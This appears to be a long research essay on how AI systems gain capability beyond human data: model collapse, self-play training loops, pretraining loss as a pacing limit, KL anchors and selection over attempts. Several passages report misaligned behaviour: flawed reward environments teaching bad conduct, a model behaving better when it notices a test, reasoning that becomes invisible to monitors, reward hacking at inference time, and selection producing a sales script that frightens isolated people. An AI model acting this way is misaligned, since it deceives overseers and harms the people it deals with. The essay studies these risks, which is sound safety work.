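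In recipes like this, "human data" could mean text that people wrote or text derived from it. AlphaProof's translated problems are human data only in the second sense. The difference matters for safety because, as noted earlier, a model that imitates another model can learn behaviour that no person shows.

The problem can also arise without anyone choosing to use synthetic data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) notes that many datasets already contain synthetic samples. Suppose models wrote 5% of the customer-service chats in a training set, and they always invented an answer when they didn't know one, which the human staff never did. A model that imitated the whole set perfectly would invent an answer in 5% of the cases where it didn't know one. A policy that always invented one would be only 3 nats from that imitator, but infinitely far from the human staff.

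### Do models get worse when they learn from their own output?

Models that learn from their own output can get worse without a good filter. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. It begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions an unusual side effect of a drug, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 answers. The sample has a 37% chance of omitting the side effect. A model that copied that sample exactly would never mention it, and neither would later models trained on its output.

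Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training models on earlier models' output, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on encyclopedia text, had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this. Later models predicted the original text less well. They wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. When each new training set included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

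Critics replied that the harsher version of this experiment discards all the old data each round, which developers have little reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that adding synthetic data to the existing data avoids collapse instead of just delaying it.

In a simple example, each model only has to learn people's average height. It estimates the average from its data, then generates a new sample of fixed size around that estimate. If each sample replaces the last one, every round adds an error of the same typical size, so after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times the first model's. If the samples accumulate instead, the hundredth sample is only 1% of the data and has little effect. The expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's, and this sum never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many rounds follow.

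In this example, the error stays bounded even though the human share of the data falls towards zero. *Position* (2025) makes the more general point that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse under some conditions but isn't always necessary.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its mathematical models, mixing in real data generally doesn't remove the harm unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. But its comparison with purely real data holds the total amount fixed, so synthetic examples replace real ones. Both results can be true, because a model's error can stay bounded and still be larger than it would have been with more real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also shows that some others still collapse.

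A reliable filter helps because it adds information the model lacks. AlphaProof learned mostly from its own proofs, but Lean rejected the false ones, so they couldn't build up in its training data. A model's own confidence is a much weaker filter. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards based on signals inside the model give early gains but then reach a limit. It also reports preliminary evidence that outside checks could avoid this limit.

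Correct answers can still become less varied, and a KL penalty might not prevent it. If a policy drops the rarest answers, which make up 5% of the reference model's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, KL(policy‖reference model) is only about 0.05 nats. KL(reference model‖policy) is infinite, because the policy gives the dropped answers zero probability.

Keeping human examples in the training data protects against this loss, but the model can still learn behaviour that no person would produce. AlphaProof, for example, trained on a mixture in which 10% of the proof steps were human. If the human and self-generated proofs covered the same situations and the model learned the mixture perfectly, it would give every human step at least a tenth of the probability that people give it. KL(people‖model) would then be at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats per step. KL(model‖people) could still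 be infinite, because the other 90% may include steps that no person would take.

### A model that writes its own exercises

Even with a perfect checker, a model can run out of useful questions. It learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, so it needs a steady supply of questions it can answer some of the time.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both writes these questions and solves them. The model first writes a short Python program and an input for it. Software accepts the task only if the program runs without an error, gives the same output twice and avoids certain packages that could do damage. The model then sees part of the task and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer. The process began with one program, which returns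 its input unchanged.

The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer earns one for tasks of suitable difficulty. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1.

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The formula therefore gives the most reward to tasks that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty.

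The main model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already specialised in programming. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though all its self-set tasks were about code. Larger models gained more, with the overall score rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. These scores come from a single attempt at each problem, so they don't show whether the loop gave the models new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

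### Removing the outside checker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and did without a program to check the answers. They start with two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction p of the answers agree with it, the challenger's reward is

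1 − 2 · |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree and zero when they all do. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and software keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these questions, with the majority answer as the target, and the next round begins.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised a four-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1. The first round accounted for 5.5 points of that gain, and a fourth round lowered the score to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues found that larger models declined later, but all three sizes they tested eventually declined. In their comparison, R-Zero still beat Absolute Zero by about 3.5 points at four billion parameters and one point at eight billion.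 About a third of the four-billion-parameter model's gain came from practising on questions written by an untrained challenger model alone.

One likely cause of the decline is that the majority-vote answers become less reliable. VentureBeat reports that 79% of them were correct in the first round and that this share fell as the questions got harder. The reward probably makes this worse because it favours questions on which the solver gives conflicting answers, and a majority vote is least reliable on those.

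The questions also become less varied. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds on an eight-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose only from 38.9 to 39.4. Most of the loss of variety happened between the first two rounds, and standard measures of variety did not detect it.

Dineen and colleagues then blocked a random quarter of the challenger's vocabulary in each batch so it couldn't keep using the same phrases. With this change, the solver reached 43.8. A four-billion-parameter model benefited less, gaining one point when they blocked 15% of the vocabulary and losing nearly two when they blocked a quarter.

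A challenger that writes questions in ordinary language can earn its reward by reusing a few templates that reliably confuse the solver. Games may avoid this problem because the rules determine whether a position is hard, so an opponent in Go can't stay challenging without improving. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds that questions can differ in wording and still require the same reasoning. Penalising repetition within a batch also doesn't stop the challenger from returning to old questions in later rounds.

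The narrowing happened even though Dineen and colleagues used a KL penalty with λ = 0.01. That penalty is only a fifth as strong as the λ = 0.05 in earlier examples, and losing variety may add little divergence in any case, as the calculation for dropped answers showed.

An outside checker doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that repeated self-play in Absolute Zero's setting did not keep improving the model. Stronger proposers wrote tasks that a solver could learn more from, but beyond a certain size, larger solvers had less to learn from them. Python can verify an answer, but it can't check whether the task is useful for training. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), when the model has nothing new to learn from the tasks, further training amounts to self-distillation,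 in which the model only learns to imitate itself.

### Practising on variants of one problem

AlphaProof practises for a particular target problem, so it has a clearer measure of which practice problems are useful. When ordinary search fails on a hard problem, a Gemini model writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps or analogous problems. The model works from 791 example pairs of problems and variants, and it uses the most promising variants to generate more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct variants for each target. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target, with Lean checking its proofs.

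At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, this method solved three of the five problems that AlphaProof attempted, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two or three days of training. On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, 12 hours of search on one of Google's TPU chips solved 43.7%. Training on variants for an average of 500 chip-days per problem raised this to 58.3%.

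The training used 1,000 times as much compute as the search, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of extra compute. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had already raised the score by 10.5 points. A longer search might have closed some of the gap.

The method also trains the model while it is in use. Search leaves AlphaProof's weights unchanged, but practising on variants of a problem changes them after someone has posed it. Checking the policy's distance from human data before deployment would miss this change. An anchor to human data would also have to apply to the specialised copy and to any later system that learned from its proofs.

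### Keeping the exercises useful

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined target problems with a proposer that keeps learning. They used 3,323 Lean problems, which a model had translated mainly from a collection of school to undergraduate mathematics problems. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which already had extensive training in Lean. For each unsolved problem, the proposer writes a simpler related one, and the solver makes eight attempts at each. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a reward for difficulty, so a hard problem earns little if it is irrelevant or unclear.

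After about 6.3 million generated outputs, the seven-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version had with four attempts at each. The new method eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This is good evidence that self-set exercises can extend what a model can solve. But Bailey and colleagues counted solutions to the same problems the model was training on, over a very long run, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones.

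They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without access to the target problems, the proposer wrote many difficult exercises, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the proposer had access but no guide, its exercises became long and convoluted. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target problems. The solver had more exercises to learn from than with the guide, but it solved fewer targets. The effect was modest. Removing the guide lowered the estimated share of targets the system could ever solve from 67.1% to 65.5%.

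Keeping the proposer fixed, as AlphaProof does, avoids this drift. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of exercise the fixed proposer could write, and then had little left to practise on.

The solver's attempts also have to stay varied. With a more common training method, they became so uniform that the solver solved each exercise either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues name a KL penalty towards the base model as one possible remedy. If it works, the penalty could help self-play continue for longer, though it would also limit how far the policy could move from the base model. But a small KL penalty didn't preserve variety in Yue and colleagues' experiments, so the remedy needs testing.

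Other recent systems use self-set tasks to train agents. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions for an agent that looks up answers with a search engine. *Tool-R0* (2026) generates tasks that require an agent to use software tools. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has a proposer explore an environment and combine what it finds into long tasks with several parts, each with its own reward. If the software can't verify when a task is complete, it discards the task and the proposer gets no reward.

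### What still ties these systems to people

The "zero data" in these systems' names and titles usually means that people write no tasks or answers for the training loop. People still influence the loop in other ways, beginning with the pretrained model. Absolute Zero's method improved the seven-billion-parameter Qwen programming model by 10.2 points, but an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 3.2. The programming model also started with a lower mathematics score than the general Qwen model of the same size and finished with a higher one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its greater skill with code.

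People also choose the verifier and the language of the tasks. Absolute Zero can practise only on problems that can be written as deterministic Python programs. AlphaProof depends on the human-written definitions in Mathlib, and because that library had gaps, a separate system had to handle the Olympiad's geometry problem. Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics would also require inventing new concepts, whereas AlphaProof works with a fixed library of them.

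Human judgement also enters in less obvious places. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions by repeatedly reading the generated problems and telling the guide to penalise the flaws they noticed. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer for tasks whose training effect points in the same direction as that of a set of reference problems. For programming, the reference problems come from outside the loop and include correct solutions.

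These ties influence what the system learns, but they don't limit how far its policy can move. Lean accepts any valid proof, including one that no mathematician would think of or be able to follow. Harmless tasks don't guarantee human-like reasoning either. Zhao and colleagues trained their Llama model only on small programming puzzles, yet they report that it occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought".

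The ties help explain where these systems stall. A proposer can judge the difficulty of a programming task from the solver's success rate, but a poem or a legal argument has no agreed success rate. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that self-set tasks in such areas may swing between trivial and far too hard. It also warns that proposers are likely to mostly produce tidy, familiar tasks that resemble their pretraining data and neglect rarer material, such as subtle metaphors. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to make up for the missing success rate by training a judge alongside the challenger and solver, but a judge trained in the same loop could come to share their mistakes.

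Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly. But people also have teachers, colleagues and real-world results to correct them, which a model that learns only from its own judgement lacks.

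## When one source of gains is limited, do others make up for it?

When one source of capability gains is limited, others can make up for it, at least for a few years. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text, but its finished models got much better, largely through reinforcement learning. However, an anchor that keeps a policy close to human data would restrict reinforcement learning itself, and recent progress has been fastest when prediction and later training improved together. A developer with an anchored policy could therefore expect other sources to make up for some of the lost gains, but probably not all of them.

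### What the shift hypothesis requires

The shift hypothesis says that if developers keep a policy close to human data, capability gains will move to other parts of the system. For this to happen, the constraint must block some gains that developers want, and there must be other sources of capability that it does not limit. Those sources must also yield enough to replace the blocked gains, and developers must choose to invest in them.

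Anchoring a policy to a reference model often limits its gains very little, because many recent training recipes have no KL penalty and even an explicit limit can be loose on a long task. The policy then keeps improving, so gains don't have to come from elsewhere. An anchor matters most for skills that the reference model almost never shows.

Keeping a policy close to human data also partly limits other sources of gains, because synthetic data, self-set tasks and many scaffolds depend on retraining the policy. Under a tight limit, a developer could buy a better search engine for an agent but might be unable to teach the agent when to search.

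No frontier developer has worked under a tight anchor, so it is harder to test whether the alternatives yield enough and whether developers pursue them. The best substitute for such a case is the recent history of pretraining, which contributed little to OpenAI's progress for almost three years and then sped up.

### Measuring prediction and capability

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Labs could agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he praised the loss as a research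 tool but argued that using it as a limit has serious drawbacks.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to the next token, "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 40% gives 0.92 and 50% gives 0.69. The model's loss is the average over all tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to about 47%.

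The capability scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. On the public version in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released 14 months later, scores 150. The size of a point depends on how the index is built, so ten points near the bottom of the scale may not mean the same improvement as ten near the top.

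Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the index. The Chinese technology outlet Synced gives these figures from Kaplan's post in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
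| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

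### Capability rose while loss stood still

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. Epoch AI's public index shows a similar rise, from about 128 to 147. The main change was large-scale reinforcement learning, though some of the gain came from the extra compute o1 and o3 used for each answer.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without that kind of reasoning training, shows roughly what better prediction can do alone. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher than GPT-4o but 12 points lower than o3. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its capability but no maximum.

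The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points at the same loss, and the newest models also differ in score at similar losses. In August 2026, an internal Anthropic model had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, but scored 3.6 points lower. Opus 5.5 had a higher loss of 0.243 but outscored the internal model by 1.6 points.

OpenAI had the longest stretch of flat loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. The score on the public index rose from 126 to 152. This is strong evidence that capability can keep growing when one major source of gains contributes little, but it doesn't show that the other sources fully made up for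 it. OpenAI might have progressed even faster if pretraining had also improved.

### How much progress would remain?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain if base models' loss, their error in predicting text, stopped falling. The analysis covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after its training data ended. He then used a simple statistical model to predict each finished model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss.

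Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) didn't depend on a lower loss. If these figures held under a limit on loss, improvements that now take a year would take nearly two.

Ivanov presents this as the most that a limit could slow progress, because developers could put more effort into later training. But progress could slow by more than half. Developers of open-weight models can learn from stronger models elsewhere, which benefit from better pretraining. For example, GLM-5's developers used GPT-5.2 and other strong models to find suitable hard problems. If a limit applied to every company, this help would become scarcer. The sample contains only open-weight models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result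 applies to the leading closed ones.

Reinforcement learning may also be a compute-intensive replacement. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that it is very inefficient compared with pretraining, because the model learns so little from each attempt. A pass/fail check provides at most one bit of information, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.011 bits per attempt, because nearly every result is an expected failure. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. At GPT-4o's loss, 10,000 tokens of text contain about 13,000 bits of information that the model didn't predict.

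This comparison exaggerates the difference in useful information, because most of those 13,000 bits are incidental details, such as a programmer's choice of variable names, while the single bit from a test tells us whether the program works. But the problem gets worse on longer and harder tasks, where each attempt takes more compute and fewer attempts succeed. Those are the tasks on which developers would most need a replacement for better pretraining.

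### Better prediction can make later training more productive

Pretraining can reduce this inefficiency. If a better base model succeeds once in ten attempts instead of once in a thousand, each attempt provides about 0.47 bits of information on average, roughly 40 times as much. The policy also needs to change less to become reliable. The effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning would then multiply, so limiting either would reduce what developers get from the other. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support this on a small scale, since further reinforcement learning helped more when the models had learned from more human games.

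OpenAI's recent figures fit the same pattern. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Capability gains have also sped up, though by less. OpenAI gained about 9.5 points a year on the public index from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It then gained about 24 points in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly three times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the figure for Astra comes from Anthropic's version of the index, which differs from the public one by two or three points for some models. METR also found that the index had not accelerated as much as the loss, according to 机器之心.

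The two trends would speed up together even if the effects of pretraining and later training only added to each other. Ivanov's statistical model adds the effects of loss and release date, with no interaction term, and explains 90% of the variation in scores. But effects that add on one scale can multiply on another. If every ten points on the index doubled the length of the tasks a model could complete, and pretraining and reinforcement learning each added ten points, the tasks would become four times as long. To separate the two possibilities, a developer could give the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses and compare the gains on tasks with a natural scale, such as length.

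AI's own contribution to research may also explain the faster progress. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks this contribution probably accounts for most of the speedup.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, Anthropic's acceleration is more evidence that later training improves capabilities and less evidence that better prediction does.

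### Doubts about the loss figures

OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Ord objects that newer models train on more code, so they could improve on this test without getting better at predicting text in general. Ivanov's results suggest this matters little, at least for open models. Measuring the loss on code, web text or a miscellaneous mixture gave similar rankings, and the choice barely changed the estimate of 52%.

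Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens. If the published figures don't correct for this, the losses of the oldest models aren't comparable with those of the rest.

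It would also help to know whether AI tools wrote some of the code in the test. If they did, newer models might predict it more easily because it resembles their own output. A lower loss would then be a poor sign that the base model had become closer to human data.

These doubts mainly affect the sudden acceleration in 2026 and the comparison with GPT-4. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is more reliable, because their losses are so similar that a moderate error in the test probably would not explain a 22-point difference in capability.

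### Does later training add capability or draw it out?

Pachocki writes that training a predictor on a very large body of data produces intelligence, and that the other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" it. Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model use that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply the knowledge to a task. On this view, a developer could get more out of the same base model for a while, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3, but would eventually need a better one.

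overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that OpenAI began to get groundbreaking mathematical results from a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal model from November had already reached 0.732, so this prediction may soon be testable.

Kaplan's examples show that developers can draw out a lot of capability, but they don't contradict Pachocki's account of where that capability originates. The two views make different predictions about the long run. If later training only draws out what the model learned from prediction, progress at a fixed loss should eventually flatten. Ivanov's straight line fits the data well with no flattening, but 18 months is a short time in which to see any.

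Kaplan is more concerned about the risks of relying on later training. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model bad behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese site ifeng (凤凰网科技), says that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could lead companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models.

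Kaplan supports this with automated tests of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. The larger models, which had stronger pretraining, showed less misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

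Strong base models also carry risks. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that monitor models will improve too, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning more dangerous. This argument depends on whether monitors improve as quickly as models learn to work without written reasoning, and we can't tell that from the published figures.

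### Would developers turn to other sources?

Developers have strong reasons to look elsewhere when one source stops producing gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and observed that major companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning at run time. No rule forced this shift. The companies returned to pretraining once it became productive again, which suggests that developers use whichever source is most productive at the time rather than permanently replacing one with another.

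Computing power is another example. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. California and New York use that threshold to decide which models face extra safety obligations. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed so much that the computing used in a single training run is now a poor guide to capability. There is no sign that Anthropic stayed under the threshold on purpose, but a limit like this would have done little to slow it down.

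Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's point that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better training methods. A limit would then delay some gains and allow larger ones afterwards. Companies could also make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they adjust the learning rate near the end of training. This would cost a company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss.

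Because of problems like these, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power companies use for all capabilities work. Their definition is deliberately broad because they would rather include some harmless work than let companies escape the limit by relabeling their research. A broad limit would make it harder for companies to shift from one source of gains to another, but someone would still have to decide which work counts.

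Developers must also be willing to shift their effort to other sources of gains. In late November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for security and alignment research. If it keeps to that plan, most of the effort freed by the delay won't go into other sources of capability. But this is a voluntary pause by a company worried about safety, so it is weak evidence of how a competitor would respond to a limit it didn't want.

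### A loss limit is not an anchor

A limit on loss restricts how close a base model can get to human text, while an anchor restricts how far later training can move the policy from the base model. Pretraining loss equals KL(data‖model) plus a constant, so a lower loss on human text means the base model is closer to that text. A rule that stopped the loss from falling would therefore stop base models from becoming better imitators of people, whereas an anchor would still allow that improvement.

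Ivanov gives an extreme example of the difference. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. It would comply with every rule that forbids a low loss, even though it is infinitely far from human text by that measure.

OpenAI's history therefore shows that progress can continue for years when an important source of gains stalls, but reinforcement learning was the replacement. With a tight anchor, OpenAI might have lost much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. How much depends on how far those policies moved from their base models, which outsiders don't know. The ten-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is a better guide to what an anchored developer could still achieve through pretraining, but it is a single comparison, and GPT-4.5 was a larger model.

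An anchor would also push effort in the opposite direction from a loss limit, towards better base models, search and tools. If Kaplan is right about the risks of heavy reinforcement learning, this direction is safer, although unwritten reasoning would then be a greater concern.

The acceleration in 2026 is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep an anchor, because a better base model can reduce the drift that a new skill requires. If better pretraining raises the success rate on a task from one in a million to one in a thousand, the closest policy that always succeeds is 6.9 nats away instead of 13.8. But this brings the policy closer to human behavior only if the base model still learns mainly from people. If developers raise the success rate by adding other models' solutions to the pretraining data, the measured drift still halves, but the policy may be no closer to anything a person would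 do.

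## Can a whole system be held close to human behaviour?

Developers could limit a whole system and not just its policy, but nobody has shown that this prevents inhuman plans without also preventing much of the superhuman work people want. Most proposed limits have only been described in theory or tested in small experiments. The best-tested one rewards an AI for steps whose value people can foresee, regardless of the results. It stopped several kinds of cheating, but it would probably also rule out brilliant strategies that no one understands in advance.

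### Building a strong system from human-sized steps

Some researchers hope that a large arrangement of steps could be both capable and safe if each step is one a person might take and approve. Paul Christiano's proposal for building such a system is called iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A model first learns to imitate a person. The person then tackles harder questions with the help of several copies of the model, splitting each question into parts and combining the answers. The next model learns to imitate this team, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering a question with access to a model M, so each round trains M to imitate Amp(M).

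If the person consults two copies each time and the starting model is useless, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2^n − 1 people. After 20 rounds that is about a million people, none of whom does anything superhuman. The training loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but it uses a team instead of tree search and needs no outside reward. Christiano and colleagues found that this loop could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks. Christiano and Amodei, who announced the work for OpenAI, called it preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual people. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well people would direct such a team.

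The argument depends on faithful imitation, but the gap between people and their imitators, described earlier, applies in every round. The chance of at least one error also grows with the size of the group. If each of 1,023 simulated workers has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Whether that matters depends on how well the others check the work.

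People must also be able to split hard problems into manageable parts. That is plausible for auditing a company's accounts, but less plausible for a scientific idea that depends on one person thinking about the same material for years. Kim and colleagues' agent teams, for example, did well at financial analysis but badly at planning.

Finally, the system's overall behaviour has to be acceptable, as well as each step. Large organisations sometimes do harm that no employee intended, even though each employee did a reasonable job. Having a person direct the team should reduce this risk, but selecting the team's work by its results can increase it again.

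### How selection can spoil a chain of acceptable steps

An agent that sells home repairs by telephone might call in the evening, ask whether the customer lives alone, mention recent burglaries nearby or offer a discount that ends tonight. If it does each of these as often as salespeople do, in one call out of ten, and chooses them independently, all four will occur together in one call out of 10,000. That combination frightens isolated people into buying.

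Suppose the system drafts 10,000 scripts and keeps the one that a simulator predicts will sell most. There is a 63% chance that at least one script contains all four steps, and if fear sells best, the system will choose such a script. A supervisor who approved each step separately would have had no reason to object. The policy's weights haven't changed, so a KL penalty on the policy can't prevent this.

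A better imitator would give the full combination a much lower probability than one in 10,000, because a decent salesperson who noticed where the call was heading would usually stop. But enough attempts would still produce it.

### Putting selection in the distance budget

One remedy is to measure how far the system's final behaviour, after selection, is from human behaviour. Choosing the best of n attempts makes any outcome at most n times as likely, so with a cap of 100 attempts, the frightening script would have at most a 1% chance of being chosen.

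Limits on how much more likely any plan can become, like the one a quantilizer uses, can be multiplied to bound the combined effect of training and selection. If training makes no plan more than 400 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the system keeps the best of 50 attempts, no plan becomes more than 20,000 times as likely (a log ratio of 9.9 nats). Average KL divergences can't be combined this simply, because selection may favour the attempts on which the policy has drifted furthest.

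Such a budget allows one large search but very little repeated selection. Ten nats would allow a single choice among about 22,000 complete attempts, or only 14 choices of the better of two options. Keeping the best of eight options at each of 1,000 steps could use about 2,080 nats. Evolutionary program search, which may select thousands of times, would exhaust the budget almost immediately.

The budget would therefore greatly reduce capability wherever progress depends on building on the best earlier attempt. It would also be hard to enforce, because selection also happens when a user reruns an agent until the result looks good, or when a company tries 50 agents and sells the most profitable one. No published agent seems to operate under a budget that covers all these forms of selection.

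### When more attempts make the answer worse

A cap on attempts costs much less when the score used for selection is flawed, because beyond some point extra attempts do harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Let u be an answer's percentile on the flawed score, and let t(u) be the average true quality of answers at that percentile. The best of n attempts then has an average true quality of

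∫₀¹ t(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

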